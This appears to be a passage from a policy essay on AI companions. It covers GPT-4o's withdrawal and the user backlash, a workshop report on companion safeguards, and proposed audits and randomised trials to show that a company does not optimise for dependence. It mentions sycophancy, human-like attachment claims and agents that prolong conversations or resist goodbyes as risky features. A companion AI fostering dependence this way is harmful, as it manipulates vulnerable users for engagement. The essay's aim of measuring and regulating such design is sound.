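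Many protesters thought newer models had lost their empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this by scoring 2,100 replies from GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini in 14 emotionally difficult scenarios, and found no statistically significant difference in empathy (*p* = 0.115). A non-significant result doesn't show that the models were equally empathetic. The study also didn't test the GPT-5 model that replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Users may have missed a familiar style that an empathy score doesn't capture.

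OpenAI gave 15 days' notice of GPT-4o's final withdrawal in February 2026. It explained that newer models had settings for warmth and enthusiasm (OpenAI, 2026). Each day, 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o, which is about 900,000 people if the percentage refers to ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. More than 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model (Small, 2026, *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*). Others tried to build their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). When a company changes a model to make it safer, a home-made version of the original may lack the new safeguards.

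Retiring a model is sometimes kinder than keeping it indefinitely. Several wrongful-death suits name GPT-4o, and a company shouldn't leave a dangerous behaviour in place just because some users love the character. It could fix that behaviour quickly while preserving the character's name, memories and style, and give longer notice of changes that aren't urgent. Supporters quoted in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) asked for proper notice and respectful treatment as well as the model's return.

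UT Austin Computer Science describes a more unusual proposal to script a positive ending to the relationship, in which the AI matures and leaves. This might reduce users' anxiety, but it would replace one fiction with another, and users could still feel rejected when the AI leaves. It seems safer to launch a companion that makes few claims of attachment than to add many and remove them later.

### Where researchers and companies agree

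In November 2025, Stanford University and Anthropic held a workshop on AI companions for researchers, companies and advocacy groups. Participants came from organisations including OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Character.AI. *AI Companions* (Linthicum, Hancock and colleagues, 2026), the resulting report, describes companionship as "a mode of use, not only a product category". Safeguards should therefore apply to apps such as Replika, and also to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini when people use them as companions.

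A central theme was that companions should help people practise human relationships, not replace them. The report also calls on companies to resist incentives to maximise engagement. These principles are useful, but a company could endorse both without changing its product, because neither specifies what the company has to measure.

Participants disagreed on the details that matter most for design: how much emotional intimacy a companion should foster, how far to restrict erotic role-play for adults, and when protecting adults becomes paternalism. The report favours checking age on the device instead of in each app, but acknowledges that no trusted third-party system exists to do this at scale. It also leaves open whether companions do more good than harm.

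### How a company could show that it does not optimise for dependence

A company could start by disclosing what it optimises its agents for. An auditor would need to see the scores used in training, the instructions given to characters and the results the company uses to choose which version to release. If the company favours versions that bring more return visits or longer chats, it should have to show that these increases don't come from dependence.

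Usage logs alone can't show this, so the company would also have to ask users. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) includes a question about spending more time with a companion than intended, which comes close to measuring attention capture. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) includes questions about emotional dependence, such as whether losing access would cause distress. The company could combine these answers with how often users see friends, how well they sleep and how its agent responds when they say goodbye.

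A randomised comparison would make the results much more convincing. Before each major release, the company could randomly assign some users to the new version and others to one with fewer engagement features, then survey both groups after one month and again after six. With about 6,300 people answering in each group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, smaller than most of the trials above could detect. To increase engagement, Chai has already compared versions on groups of 10,000 users, so the sample size isn't an obstacle.

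The company should also commit in advance to a rule for acting on the results. For example, it might agree not to release a version that raises both use and dependence, even if users like it. Without such a rule, it could publish the bad result and release the version anyway.

Experiments like this would also help regulators. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) lists sycophancy, human-like design, prolonging conversations and poor options for leaving them as risky features, but finds little evidence so far that they cause harm across the population.

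Linthicum and colleagues recommend partnerships in which companies provide data and academics provide independence. Independence is hard to maintain if the company chooses the questions, pays the researchers and can stop them publishing. A regulator could appoint the auditors and charge the company for the work. The auditors would choose the sample and the measures, run their analysis on the company's systems so that private conversations stay there, and publish the results without needing the company's approval.
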